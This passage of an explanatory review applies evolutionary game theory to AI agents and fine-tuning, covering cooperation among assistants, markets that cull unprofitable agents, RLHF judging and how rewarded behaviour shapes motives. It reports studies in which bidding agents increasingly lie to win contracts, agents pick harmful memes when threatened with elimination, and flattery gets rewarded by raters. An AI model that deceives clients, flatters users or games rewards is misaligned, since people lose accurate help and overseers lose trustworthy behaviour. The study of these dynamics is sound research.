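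In one robustness check that fits this explanation, the researchers raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out luck in the draw of partners. In the public goods game with groups of 4, the Collective share stayed at 40% and welfare efficiency fell only from 65% to 63%. Cooperation there doesn't seem to depend on a few users being lucky in their partners.

The collective-risk game is harder for Collective users because the group's total is highest when exactly half its members contribute, and these users' programs contribute too often. A Selfish program in such a group can keep its unit without endangering the shared benefit, so it earns more and spreads.

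### How much depends on selection strength

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation with weaker and stronger selection. In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude kept a majority at every strength and in every game, and welfare efficiency never rose above 26%. The results for groups of 4 were much less stable:

| Game, groups of 4 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: Collective users | 53% | 40% | 18% |
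| Public goods: welfare efficiency | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Collective risk: Collective users | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Collective risk: welfare efficiency | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Common pool: Collective users | 61% | 56% | 12% |
| Common pool: welfare efficiency | 83% | 91% | 94% |

In two of the three games, which attitude is more common depends on β, which measures how strongly users respond to payoffs. A forecaster who doesn't know β therefore can't predict which attitude would prevail in small groups.

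The common-pool results also show that an attitude is a poor guide to behaviour. As β rises, Collective users almost disappear, yet welfare improves because Selfish Gemini takes over, reaching 87% of users at a β of 4. Its programs manage the resource well in groups of 4, even when they play only one another. An analyst who tracked only users' instructions would have forecast a collapse.

Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive", and that description fits these results. The danger in large groups appears under every setting they tried, but the exact shares depend on settings that nobody has measured for real users.

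### What other experiments found

Other experiments let language models play in pairs, where an agent can respond directly to its partner's behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most began with two copies of each of ten standard strategies and of two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. After each of five phases, types multiplied according to the square of their score relative to the average. Squaring makes selection harsher.

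The outcome depended on how long matches were expected to last. In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so the average match lasted 1.3 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. When the chance of ending was 10%, the OpenAI agent finished slightly ahead of Gemini, with three copies to two.

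When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the population containing these two models did not change at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium, but their rounding rule could produce the same result. A type with two copies gains a third only if it scores at least about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores at least about 13% below. Smaller advantages have no effect, although they would accumulate in a large population. They also ran each tournament only once. The collapse of cooperation in very short matches is the most convincing result, because the effect was large and game theory predicts it.

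Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied agents that write programs and can read their opponents' code. All the agents ran on the language model Kimi-K2, but their instructions differed. Some were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. The researchers measured how much each type earned against each other type and put the results into the replicator equation.

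In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types were both stable, so which one wins depends on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. Two players move around a grid collecting coins. Each coin earns its collector a point, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because a program that repeats the opponent's last move is simple to write and hard to exploit. The Coin Game has no such simple rule. Whether a cooperative assistant persists may therefore depend on how easily it can recognise and respond to exploitation.

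Letting agents talk to one another may also help. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the replicator equation to neutral, deceptive and benevolent agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and finds that communication shifts the population towards benevolent cooperators. But their advantage over neutral agents can be very small. In the paper's payoff table, a benevolent agent earns 2.34 per round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents earn 2.33 each. Willis and colleagues' assistants cannot talk to one another, so the results may be too pessimistic for systems where assistants can negotiate.

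An earlier experiment illustrates how hard it can be to attribute a change to selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Partners never met again, but donors could see how recipients had recently behaved. After twelve rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable increase. Results also diverged between runs with the same model.

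The selection rule was the same for all three models, so it alone can't explain why they moved in different directions. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the design can't rule out a bias in how new agents rewrite the strategies they read. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random.

### When people copy how others use AI

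People can also copy how others use AI. In the model from *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, using AI to replace one's own work displaces using it to complement that work, because of how people learn a skill.

In every generation, each person tries to learn from the most skilled person available. Most learners fall short, but results vary, and a few surpass the person they copied. If z is the skill of the best person, a the typical shortfall and s the spread of the results, a learner's average skill is

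z − a + 0.577s

where 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided distribution that the model assumes. Both uses of AI reduce the shortfall and the spread. In one of the paper's illustrations, complementary use cuts the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half. People who substitute then come out ahead by 0.3a − 0.26s on average.

Everyone learns from the same best person, so z drops out of the comparison and the gap is the same whatever the mix of users. If the shortfall is more than about 0.87 times the spread, substitution spreads from any starting mix and is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. The paper reaches the same conclusion by simulating payoffs and putting them into the replicator equation.

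Substitution does harm in the long run because progress depends on the rare learners who surpass those they learn from. Substitution makes results vary less, so fewer people surpass them and the next generation has less to build on. In the simulations, populations that used AI as a complement overtook those that used it as a substitute after 18 generations. But when everyone mixes freely, people who substitute can also learn from the exceptional complementary users, so they share the benefit without the drawbacks of complementary use.

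Lasting boundaries between groups can reverse the outcome from substitution to complementary use. In one simulation, 1,000 people belonged to three groups and had 85% of their encounters within their own group. Complementary use gradually took over because the groups that relied on it pulled ahead and others copied them, whereas substitution won when there were no groups. Across a larger set of runs, complementary use spread only when more than about 90% of encounters were within groups.

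That condition is hard to meet for AI tools, since people can easily see how others use them. It also differs from the mechanism in Willis and colleagues' experiment, where new groups form for every game and cooperation survives only because the groups are small. The model has little empirical support so far. Nobody has properly validated the underlying theory of cultural learning, as the paper acknowledges. The effects of AI on shortfall and spread are assumptions.

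### Does the result depend on imitation?

When users copy the assistants that earn more than others, a behaviour can spread even if it earns little. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a version of the collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster may wipe out everyone's remaining units. The researchers measured what five language models earned in mixed groups, then used the Fermi rule and a small-mutation Markov chain to calculate which would prevail.

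When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups failed more often. All six players face the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less than the others has a higher expected payoff, even if that player causes the failure. When the population grew to 30, still playing in groups of six, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share at moderate and high risk. Users could then copy people from other groups, where fair contributors kept 20 units each.

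A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of how many assistants share a resource and how widely users look when they compare results. Willis and colleagues found that cooperation is harder to sustain when more assistants share a resource, while Huynh and colleagues found that it can be easier to sustain when users compare results more widely.

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove a general limit on how far cooperation can spread through imitation. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population, and mutation favours neither behaviour, the average long-run share of cooperators can't exceed one half under the Fermi rule and similar forms of imitation.

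This holds even where cooperating benefits the cooperator. If four players equally share a pot that grows sixfold, a player who contributes one unit gets 1.5 units back from it. A free-rider in the same group still earns one unit more than a contributor, because both receive the same share and the free-rider also keeps the unit they didn't contribute. Imitators therefore copy the free-rider, although each loses half a unit by switching.

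Foster and colleagues compared imitation with two other rules. Under introspection, people estimate what they themselves would earn after switching. Under aspiration, they become more likely to switch the further their payoff falls below a target. Both rules produced majorities of cooperators in 90% of the settings where contributing raises the contributor's own payoff. Neither rule produced a majority in any setting where free-riding gives the higher payoff, as in a true social dilemma.

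In a single round of Willis and colleagues' public goods game, free-riding earns more than contributing, so replacing imitation with introspection would not produce a cooperative majority. Over 20 rounds it could, because a free-rider among three of the conditional contributors described earlier earns 21.5 units in total but would earn 40 by adopting their strategy. An introspective user would notice this gain, so the choice between imitation and introspection could matter a great deal in small groups. In large groups, one user's switch would rarely be enough to restore cooperation.

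### Loyalty, switching costs and hidden payoffs

Willis and colleagues note that their model omits brand loyalty and switching costs. A switching cost that is the same for everyone would mostly slow the process. Suppose one assistant earns 1 unit more than another and β is 1. Under the Fermi rule, users of the worse assistant copy a user of the better one 73% of the time, and the reverse happens 27% of the time. A switching cost of 3 units lowers those chances to 12% and 2%. The better assistant still gains users, but at about a fifth of the speed.

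Loyalty to one brand, by contrast, can make the worse assistant spread. If only users of the worse assistant feel a 3-unit reluctance to leave, they switch 12% of the time, while users of the better one still switch 27% of the time. Anyone forecasting for real products would need to know whether such loyalty favours selfish or cooperative assistants.

A more serious problem is that users may not know how well their assistants perform. The simulated users tell each other how satisfied they are, and the model treats satisfaction as equal to payoff. Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment gives a reason to doubt that the two are equal. Claude agents negotiated sales of real belongings for the company's employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person, and people represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got objectively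 better outcomes than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with weaker agents did not realise they were losing out.

The experiment can't show how common this is, because it had only 69 participants, all employees of the company that made the agents. But payoff differences that users don't notice, like the unnoticed harms of flattery, don't affect what they copy. Better bargaining would then not help an assistant spread, and qualities that users do notice, such as a pleasant manner, would matter more. Selfish assistants could also spread more slowly if users can't tell that someone else's assistant is taking more than its share.

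## Which behaviours spread when a market removes unprofitable agents?

A market that removes unprofitable agents favours behaviour that raises revenue or cuts costs, along with any other behaviour that tends to accompany it. The accompanying behaviour can spread without anyone noticing it, because an agent that runs out of money disappears whether or not users have compared it with its rivals. Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrate this most directly, using a simulated market.

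### An arithmetic market with two pricing rules

The twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each started with a different wording of the same plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, they all had to solve the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. They had no calculator, so the reliable way to get the answer was to write out the steps.

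Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. What else it gained or lost depended on the market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and text was free.
- In the token market, errors were free but every token of output cost 1 unit. A token is a word or part of a word.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and a program then replaced it with a reworded copy of a profitable survivor. The same language model did the rewording, and its instructions didn't mention accuracy, length or money.

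Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control without money. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and copied the prompts of randomly chosen others. Any trend in the control would come from chance or from bias in the rewriting, which Vallinder and Hughes's experiment could not rule out. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
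|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes in the control were not statistically significant, but ten runs are too few to dismiss a rise of 29 percentage points. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. If so, rewriting could explain about half of the gain in the accuracy market. Selection still had a detectable effect there, since final accuracy was significantly higher than in the control. In the token market, selection worked against any such tendency, and accuracy ended 57 points below the control.

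The agents' prompts show which behaviours spread. Late in the accuracy market, prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market read "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same one of the original twenty agents.

The average agent in the token market was still losing money at the end, earning 100 units for an answer and spending 160 on tokens. Its prompt had spread because others lost even more, which fits Lewontin's point that selection depends on relative success. Answers would probably have kept getting shorter if the market had run longer, because an agent broke even only at 100 tokens.

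### Why accuracy fell when nobody penalised it

Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together under selection because they share a cause. Across all 1,751 agents, their correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Writing out the working uses more tokens but improves arithmetic, so prompts that forbade it saved money but led to errors.

An analyst who considered only the priced trait would have drawn up a payoff table like this one for the token market:

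| Type | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Long answers (310 tokens) | −210 |
| Short answers (160 tokens) | −60 |

An agent's profit here doesn't depend on what the others do, so the replicator equation predicts that short answers take over from any starting mix. That forecast is correct, but it doesn't predict how accuracy will change. Adding the cost of errors to the table wouldn't help, because errors cost the agents nothing. The analyst also needs to know how accuracy varies with answer length among the available agents. This can be measured before selection begins, since the correlation was 0.78 even in the neutral control.

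A correlation predicts the direction of a side effect better than its size. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose 57 points as token use rose by 131, while in the token market, accuracy fell only 27 points as token use fell by 149. The correlation can also disappear when technology changes. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and correct, so charging for tokens might not reduce accuracy.

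Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both traits. For a rough forecast based on their averages, suppose careful agents are 94% accurate and use 443 tokens, while terse agents are 10% accurate and use 160. A careful agent spends 283 units more per answer but makes 0.84 fewer errors on average, so it earns more if each error costs more than about 337 units (283/0.84) on average. With a fine of 500 units, customers would have to catch about two thirds of the errors for careful agents to earn more. The forecast therefore depends on whether customers check the work, though this comparison leaves out agents between the two extremes.

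The experiment covers one language model and one kind of task, and its agents never traded or communicated. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot. The two markets differ in two rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. The researchers present the result as proof that such evolution can happen under simple conditions, and they don't estimate how often it happens in real markets.

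### When useful work pays

The same mechanism can improve performance if agents earn money for success at the task. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) describes a population of agents that bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the agent that completes the task collects a reward. An agent can therefore earn money by leaving the problem in a state that others will pay to continue from. A program deletes agents whose wealth becomes negative, and adds variants of the rich agents and revised versions of the ones that failed.

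On a standard set of mathematics problems, selection and rewriting together raised the score of agents with tight answer-length limits from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that a single unrestricted agent scored with the same language model.

Actually removing agents can also have the opposite effect from threatening to remove them. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten language models earned points by choosing internet memes to post. Some memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about a public figure. When the prompt warned that unsuccessful agents faced elimination, every model chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average.

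These choices usually reduced the agents' earnings. Harmful memes often offered the highest initial reward, but moderators removed 30% of them, which made them the worse option on average in every scenario. In a tournament among the ten models, the three that posted the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that posted the most came last. That ranking could partly reflect ability, since the bottom two were small models. Stronger evidence is that nine of the ten agents would have earned more if each harmful choice had instead earned that agent's average result from high-quality humorous memes.

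The tournament involved no copying, so it didn't test selection. But its payoffs suggest that less harmful agents would spread in a market that removed the poorest agents and copied the richest, even if the threat of removal made each agent behave worse. This forecast depends on the moderation rate, which the researchers chose. With laxer moderation, harmful memes could become more profitable.

### Why deceptive bidders are not yet an evolutionary result

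Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evolving Deception* that competition makes deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In their experiment, two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 business scenarios. Each agent knows its own true costs, skills and delivery times, but the client sees only what the bidders say. In one typical scenario, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, but one bidder is too slow and the other too expensive, so both can gain by lying.

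After a session of up to five rounds, one bidder reviews it and rewrites its own instructions. When the prompt allowed deception, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 12% to 56%. When the prompt didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

Each bidder in Ying and colleagues' experiment adapted individually, changing its own instructions in response to experience, as a salesperson might change a pitch. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, behaviour changed because some prompts left more copies than others, and no agent learned anything. Ying and colleagues' experiment had no population, no copying of successful bidders and no test of whether a rare rival could spread. It would become a selection experiment if a program copied the winners' instructions to new bidders, with each agent's rewriting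 as a source of mutation.

If one of two bidders always gets the contract, two deceivers who meet each win half the time on average. Deception is therefore evolutionarily stable if an honest bidder wins less than half its contests against a deceptive one. The experiment doesn't provide that win rate, because the bidders already lied in at least 84% of sessions before any rewriting. Instructions to compete honestly didn't produce an honest type either. Google's Gemini won every contract in a smaller test with those instructions, but about 40% of its turns still contained deception.

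The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. Before the rewriting, no model won more than 12% of contracts as first bidder or 8% as second bidder, even though the client was told to choose one of the two. The experiment gives good reason to expect agents to lie when lying helps them win and the client can't check, but it doesn't establish that liars would take over a market, particularly one where clients remember who misled them.

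### Can a careful agent displace an approval-seeking one?

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community whose members do remember. The first genie is an AI agent that does whatever makes users believe it has granted their wishes. The second checks each possible response for harm arising from greed, ego, aggression and deceit, then picks the least harmful, which may mean changing or refusing the request. An agent becomes less common in this model when users leave it, not when it goes bankrupt. Users compare how well the two agents seem to serve them and switch according to the Fermi rule.

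The model rests on five main assumptions:

- Users can eventually tell when an agent didn't really fulfil a request.
- Users tell one another about their experiences.
- The community's record of harm grows and never shrinks.
- Users hear from a broad enough range of people that their information reflects the share of the community using each agent.
- The community draws on a shared pool of resources, such as computing power or patience, that never refills.

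Users also care to some extent about harm to others. If they didn't, they would have little reason to choose an agent that left them worse off to protect the community.

Let X be the share of users who have the audited agent, and let s(X) be the share whom the community's experience has reached, which rises with X. If s is the same for both agents and what users learn does not fade, the audited agent's perceived advantage is

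u + W − M − B + (A + B) × s(X)

Here u is the audited agent's advantage in private usefulness, which is negative if it serves the individual user less well. W is the value users place on the harm it avoids, M is how much the approval-seeking agent exaggerates its success, and B is how much uninformed users underrate the audited agent. A is the part of M that users can correct by sharing their experience.

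One of Lewis-Sandy's examples sets M and W at 1, A at 0.8, B at 0.3 and u at −0.1, which makes the perceived advantage −0.4 + 1.1 × s(X). If s(X) equals X, the advantage reaches zero at a critical adoption level of 0.4/1.1, or about 36%. Below this level, users drift back to the approval-seeking agent, and above it, the audited agent will most likely take over. The candid and flattering example showed the same bistability, with a threshold of two thirds.

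For the audited agent to be favoured in the long run, Lewis-Sandy requires its perceived advantage to meet three conditions. The advantage must never fall as adoption rises. It must be negative when nobody has the agent and positive when everybody does. Its values at X and 1 − X must never add up to less than zero, so that the agent's advantage when common at least offsets its disadvantage when rare. In the example, the two values always add up to 0.3.

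Being favoured in the long run may not help the audited agent if the resource pool runs out first. A pattern of harm has to become visible before then. The audited agent must also spread from a single user past the critical level, despite the pressure on users to switch back. The chance of this happening by luck shrinks exponentially as the community grows.

Suppose β is 1 in the example, the pool can support a billion requests, and someone tries the audited agent afresh once for every thousand requests an average user makes. Lewis-Sandy's condition for reaching dominance in time then holds for communities of up to 61 people. A pool a million times larger raises the limit only to 216. There is also a lower limit, here 8 people, above which the theorem guarantees that the audited agent is favoured. These figures count independent sources of information, so a large community whose members repeat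 the same few stories counts as a small one.

The upper limit applies when adoption starts with one person. An employer or government that gave the audited agent to half the community at once would start adoption above the critical level.

Fixation can lock in harm because once everyone uses the audited agent, nobody has a rival's results to report. A newcomer's agent also faces the same disadvantage that the audited agent once faced. If a harm appears only after the takeover, the community discovers it when there is no other agent left to imitate.

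A badly designed audit could also cause lasting harm. Suppose the audit measures only deceit, while the community cares equally about deceit and greed. An agent that reduces harm from deceit by 2 units but increases harm from greed by 3 improves its audit score by 2 and leaves the community worse off by 1. Lewis-Sandy calculates that such an agent could still take over if its extra usefulness to individuals were worth at least about 0.8 times the rival's exaggeration, M. But the model assumes that the audited agent is never more useful to the individual than its rival, so this danger, unlike the delayed-harm problem, arises only without that assumption.

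The lock-in is also less absolute outside the model, where a developer could correct the audit or a regulator could intervene. The assumption that users recognise bad results is more doubtful. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment, people with weaker agents didn't realise they were getting worse deals. Lewis-Sandy offers no data on how quickly users notice bad results, so the model identifies the conditions a careful agent would need to spread but doesn't show that any real community meets them.

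### When the users are what evolves

Selection can also change who uses an AI system. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) treats groups of users as the types and the accuracy of each group's predictions as its fitness. Groups that get accurate predictions grow, perhaps because satisfied users invite friends, while poorly served groups shrink. The developer may then retrain the system on data from the new mix of users, which changes how well it serves each group.

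If the developer never retrains, the group with the highest initial accuracy eventually displaces the others. Suppose a system is 90% accurate for one group and 80% accurate for another of equal size. Its average accuracy will rise from 85% towards 90% as the second group leaves, even though the system hasn't changed. A developer watching only the average would see this as steady improvement.

Under ideal conditions, retraining doesn't rescue the smaller group. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the developer always finds the most accurate model for the current population, every stable outcome has only one surviving group. A group that grows carries more weight in training, so the next model serves it better and it grows further. Several groups can coexist at an exact balance, but any small disturbance sets off this feedback. The initial mix can determine which group survives.

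Real training has limited data and imperfect methods, which can make coexistence stable when each group benefits more from the other's data than from its own. Saig and Rosenfeld trained a neural network on handwritten digits from two groups, one with mostly even digits and the other with mostly odd ones. They deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the examples of each group's common digits. A network trained mainly on one group memorised that group's errors, so a group that became too large reduced its own accuracy. The only equilibrium was a stable mix, with an accuracy of 80.4% out of a possible 84%.

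A mix of groups can make a network more accurate and still be unstable. In a second experiment, one group supplied ordinary photographs and the other supplied mirror images. A network trained on an equal mix was 93.5% accurate, compared with 92.6% when only one group remained, yet the population still moved towards a single group. The developer can prevent this by giving extra weight to whichever group is shrinking. If the target is an equal split and one group has grown to 60%, the developer trains as if that group made up only 40%.

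These results describe where the population ends up, not how long it takes to get there, and they assume each user belongs to one fixed group. Saig and Rosenfeld used real images but simulated users' decisions to stay or leave.

The main implication for a forecast about assistants is that payoffs measured among today's users may not last. Suppose people who dislike flattery stop using AI assistants. The remaining users would be more receptive to flattery, and developers who trained on their feedback would have more reason to make assistants flattering. A payoff table based on the original users would then underestimate how well flattering assistants do, even if no individual's preferences had changed.

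## Can fine-tuning be treated as selection?

Fine-tuning resembles selection because it makes rewarded behaviours more frequent. On average, one very simple learning rule changes behaviour exactly as selection would, following the replicator equation. The comparison fits large language models less well because all their behaviours depend on the same weights, the adjustable numbers that turn input into output. Rewarding one behaviour can therefore change many others.

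### From rewards to the replicator equation

Cross learning is a simple rule that the economist John Cross described in 1973. A learner takes action i with probability π(i) and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then raises that action's probability by αr(1 − π(i)), where α is the step size, and multiplies every other action's probability by 1 − αr.

Every positive reward makes the action that earned it more likely. An action becomes rarer only if rewards for the other actions push it down by more than its own rewards push it up. Write Rᵢ for the average reward of action i. The learner takes this action a share π(i) of the time, which raises π(i) by αRᵢ(1 − π(i)) on average. It takes each other action j a share π(j) of the time, which lowers π(i) by αRⱼπ(i). Adding up all the cases gives

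average change in π(i) = απ(i)(Rᵢ − R̄)

where R̄ is the learner's average reward. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares and rewards in place of payoffs.

Suppose an assistant is candid in 30% of its replies and flattering in the rest, raters score candid replies 0.5 and flattering ones 0.6 on average, and α is 0.1. A candid reply raises the probability of candour by 3.5 percentage points on average, and a flattering one lowers it by 1.8. But flattering replies are more frequent, so the probability of candour changes by 0.1 × 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.57) = −0.0021 per reply on average, a fall of 0.21 percentage points.

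Börgers and Sarin proved the connection in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a version of the result in which the learner's random path approaches that of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite period as the steps shrink. In a 2015 survey, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size (α) of 0.001, and the learners' paths closely followed the equation in three standard games.

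The restriction to a finite period matters for long-range forecasts because, with steps of ordinary size, a lucky run of rewards can move a learner towards an inferior action. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner stops changing once an action's probability reaches 0 or 1. The learner can therefore become permanently stuck on the inferior action, much as chance can fix an inferior type in a small population.

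Two learners that play each other also behave differently from one large population, because each has its own set of probabilities. In the earlier hawk-dove game, a single population settles at 40% hawks, but two Cross learners usually don't. If one plays hawk slightly more than 40% of the time, the other scores higher by playing dove. As the other plays dove more often, the first plays hawk even more, until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. A forecaster who applied the 40% figure to two companies' negotiating agents, each fine-tuned against the other, would therefore mispredict the behaviour of both.

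Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, changed Cross learning so that mixtures can last. At every step, their rule also nudges the learner's probabilities towards a fixed reference mix. They proved that this version follows the replicator equation with an added mutation term:

change in xᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the action's share in the reference mix and M is the strength of the nudge. In the assistant example, where flattery earns 0.1 more than candour, candour eventually disappears if M is 0. With M at 0.05 and a reference mix that is 30% candid, candour settles at about 11%. Developers who fine-tune language models often penalise departures from the original model, which has a similar effect.

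There is no comparable proof for the algorithms that developers use. Bauer and colleagues left out proximal policy optimisation, a common choice for language models, because it was too complicated to analyse in this way. Their experiments also show that intuition is a poor substitute for proof. Four learning rules approached the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, but only the one with a proof did so reliably in a version with nine choices.

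### What changes in a large network

A language model gives each possible output a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for networks, adjusts those scores, and rare behaviours spread more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. Suppose a model chooses between two behaviours, each with its own separate score, and let x be the share of one. Policy gradient moves x at 2x(1 − x) times the speed in the replicator equation, which is half the speed when the share is 50% but about a fiftieth when it is 1%. The direction is the same, so the replicator equation can still correctly predict which behaviour wins, but its estimate of how long that takes can be badly wrong.

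*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes an update that restores the replicator speed when scores are separate. The update adds to each behaviour's score the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In a real network, the same weights produce all the scores, so they are not separate.

Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for what one training step on situation x does to a network's response in another situation, x′. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states it,

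change in log-probability at x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

η is the step size, and G is the direction of score change that would most increase the error on the training example, so the minus sign makes the update reduce that error. K measures how much the scores in the two situations depend on the same weights. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. If K is zero, training on x does not affect x′, as assumed in the replicator equation. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens and adds up the effects over whole answers.

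An invented example shows how K can reverse a forecast. Suppose raters of coding help penalise flattery, lowering its score by 1 unit, while raters of personal advice reward it, raising its score by 3. If half of each change carries over to the other topic, flattery's score in coding help changes by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5. Flattery then spreads in coding help even though the coding raters penalise it. An analyst using a separate payoff table for each topic would predict that it declines there.

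Such spillovers can be large. El and Zou, whose experiment appears below, cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on narrow, unsafe data began to behave harmfully or deceptively in other domains. But spillovers may be predictable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that, in Ren and Sutherland's tests, the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable during a language model's fine-tuning. If that holds, a forecaster could measure K early in training and use it to correct the payoff table.

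The other difference is that fine-tuning usually produces one set of weights, not a population. A minority of users can keep a candid assistant when everyone else switches, but candour within a single network is only a tendency that the next update may weaken. Invasion must also be redefined for a single network. Garrido-Merchán treats a pool of trained policies as evolutionarily stable if no newly trained challenger can enter it, which suits developers who train many game-playing agents against one another. For a single network, the corresponding question is whether further training would reverse a small rise in some behaviour.

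### When the human judge is biased

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fine-tunes a model on people's comparisons between pairs of replies, usually through a reward model that imitates their choices. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) treats these comparisons as a game between two language models, each of which can be aligned or misaligned. A human judge determines the payoffs, which are the models' chances of being preferred. Model 1's chances are as follows, and model 2 wins the rest of the time.

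| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 aligned | a | 1 − ε |
| Model 1 misaligned | ε | c |

When only one model is aligned, the judge prefers it, with an error rate of ε. When both behave alike, a and c measure any favouritism, and both equal 50% if the judge is impartial. Mattsson puts these payoffs into the replicator equation with a separate population for each model.

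With an impartial judge and an ε of 10%, alignment wins more often than misalignment against either type of rival. Against an aligned rival, alignment wins 50% of the time and misalignment wins 10%. Against a misaligned rival, alignment wins 90% of the time and misalignment wins 50%. Both populations therefore become aligned from any mixed start.

Now suppose the judge likes model 2's style so much that model 1 wins only 5% of the time when both are aligned. Model 1 can raise its chance to 10% by becoming misaligned, because the judge picks a misaligned model 1 by mistake more often than it picks an aligned one on merit. If c is still 50%, model 2 does best by staying aligned, so the stable outcome is a misaligned model 1 and an aligned model 2.

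Mattsson gives a different condition for this outcome, but the payoffs don't support it. The paper puts both a and c below ε, so the judge also favours model 2 when both models are misaligned. If a and c are both 5% and model 1 is misaligned, model 2 wins 95% of the time if it is misaligned too and 90% if it is aligned, so it becomes misaligned. Model 1 then gains by becoming aligned, model 2 does the same, and the cycle starts again. Still, the long-run averages are close to Mattsson's conclusion, since model 1 is misaligned about 94% of the time and model 2 is aligned about as often.

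A more basic doubt is that the result requires a judge who strongly favours model 2 when both are aligned but picks a misaligned model 1 over it as often as an impartial judge would. If favouritism lowered that chance below 5% too, model 1 would gain nothing by becoming misaligned. In practice, both replies often come from the same model, so there is no rival to favour. Then a and c are 50%, and the outcome depends only on ε. Alignment spreads if judges prefer the aligned reply more than half the time; otherwise misalignment spreads. For flattery, the outcome therefore depends on how often raters prefer a flattering reply to a candid one.

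### Predicting motives from rewarded behaviour

Ratings and rewards are based on what a model does, but predicting its behaviour in new situations also requires knowing why it does it. AI safety researchers have addressed this with the behavioural selection model, in which the types are cognitive patterns, or computations inside a network that affect its actions. A pattern's population share is its influence, which an analyst could in principle measure by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the model's actions change. A single network then contains something like a population, although its patterns may overlap and have no clear boundaries.

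The analyst draws a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a coding agent, a pattern influences the agent's actions, which determine which tests the code passes and what score a reward model gives it. The test results and the score together determine the reward. Reward increases the pattern's influence in the deployed model, and that influence affects events in the world. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it favours increase its own influence through the effects shown in the graph.

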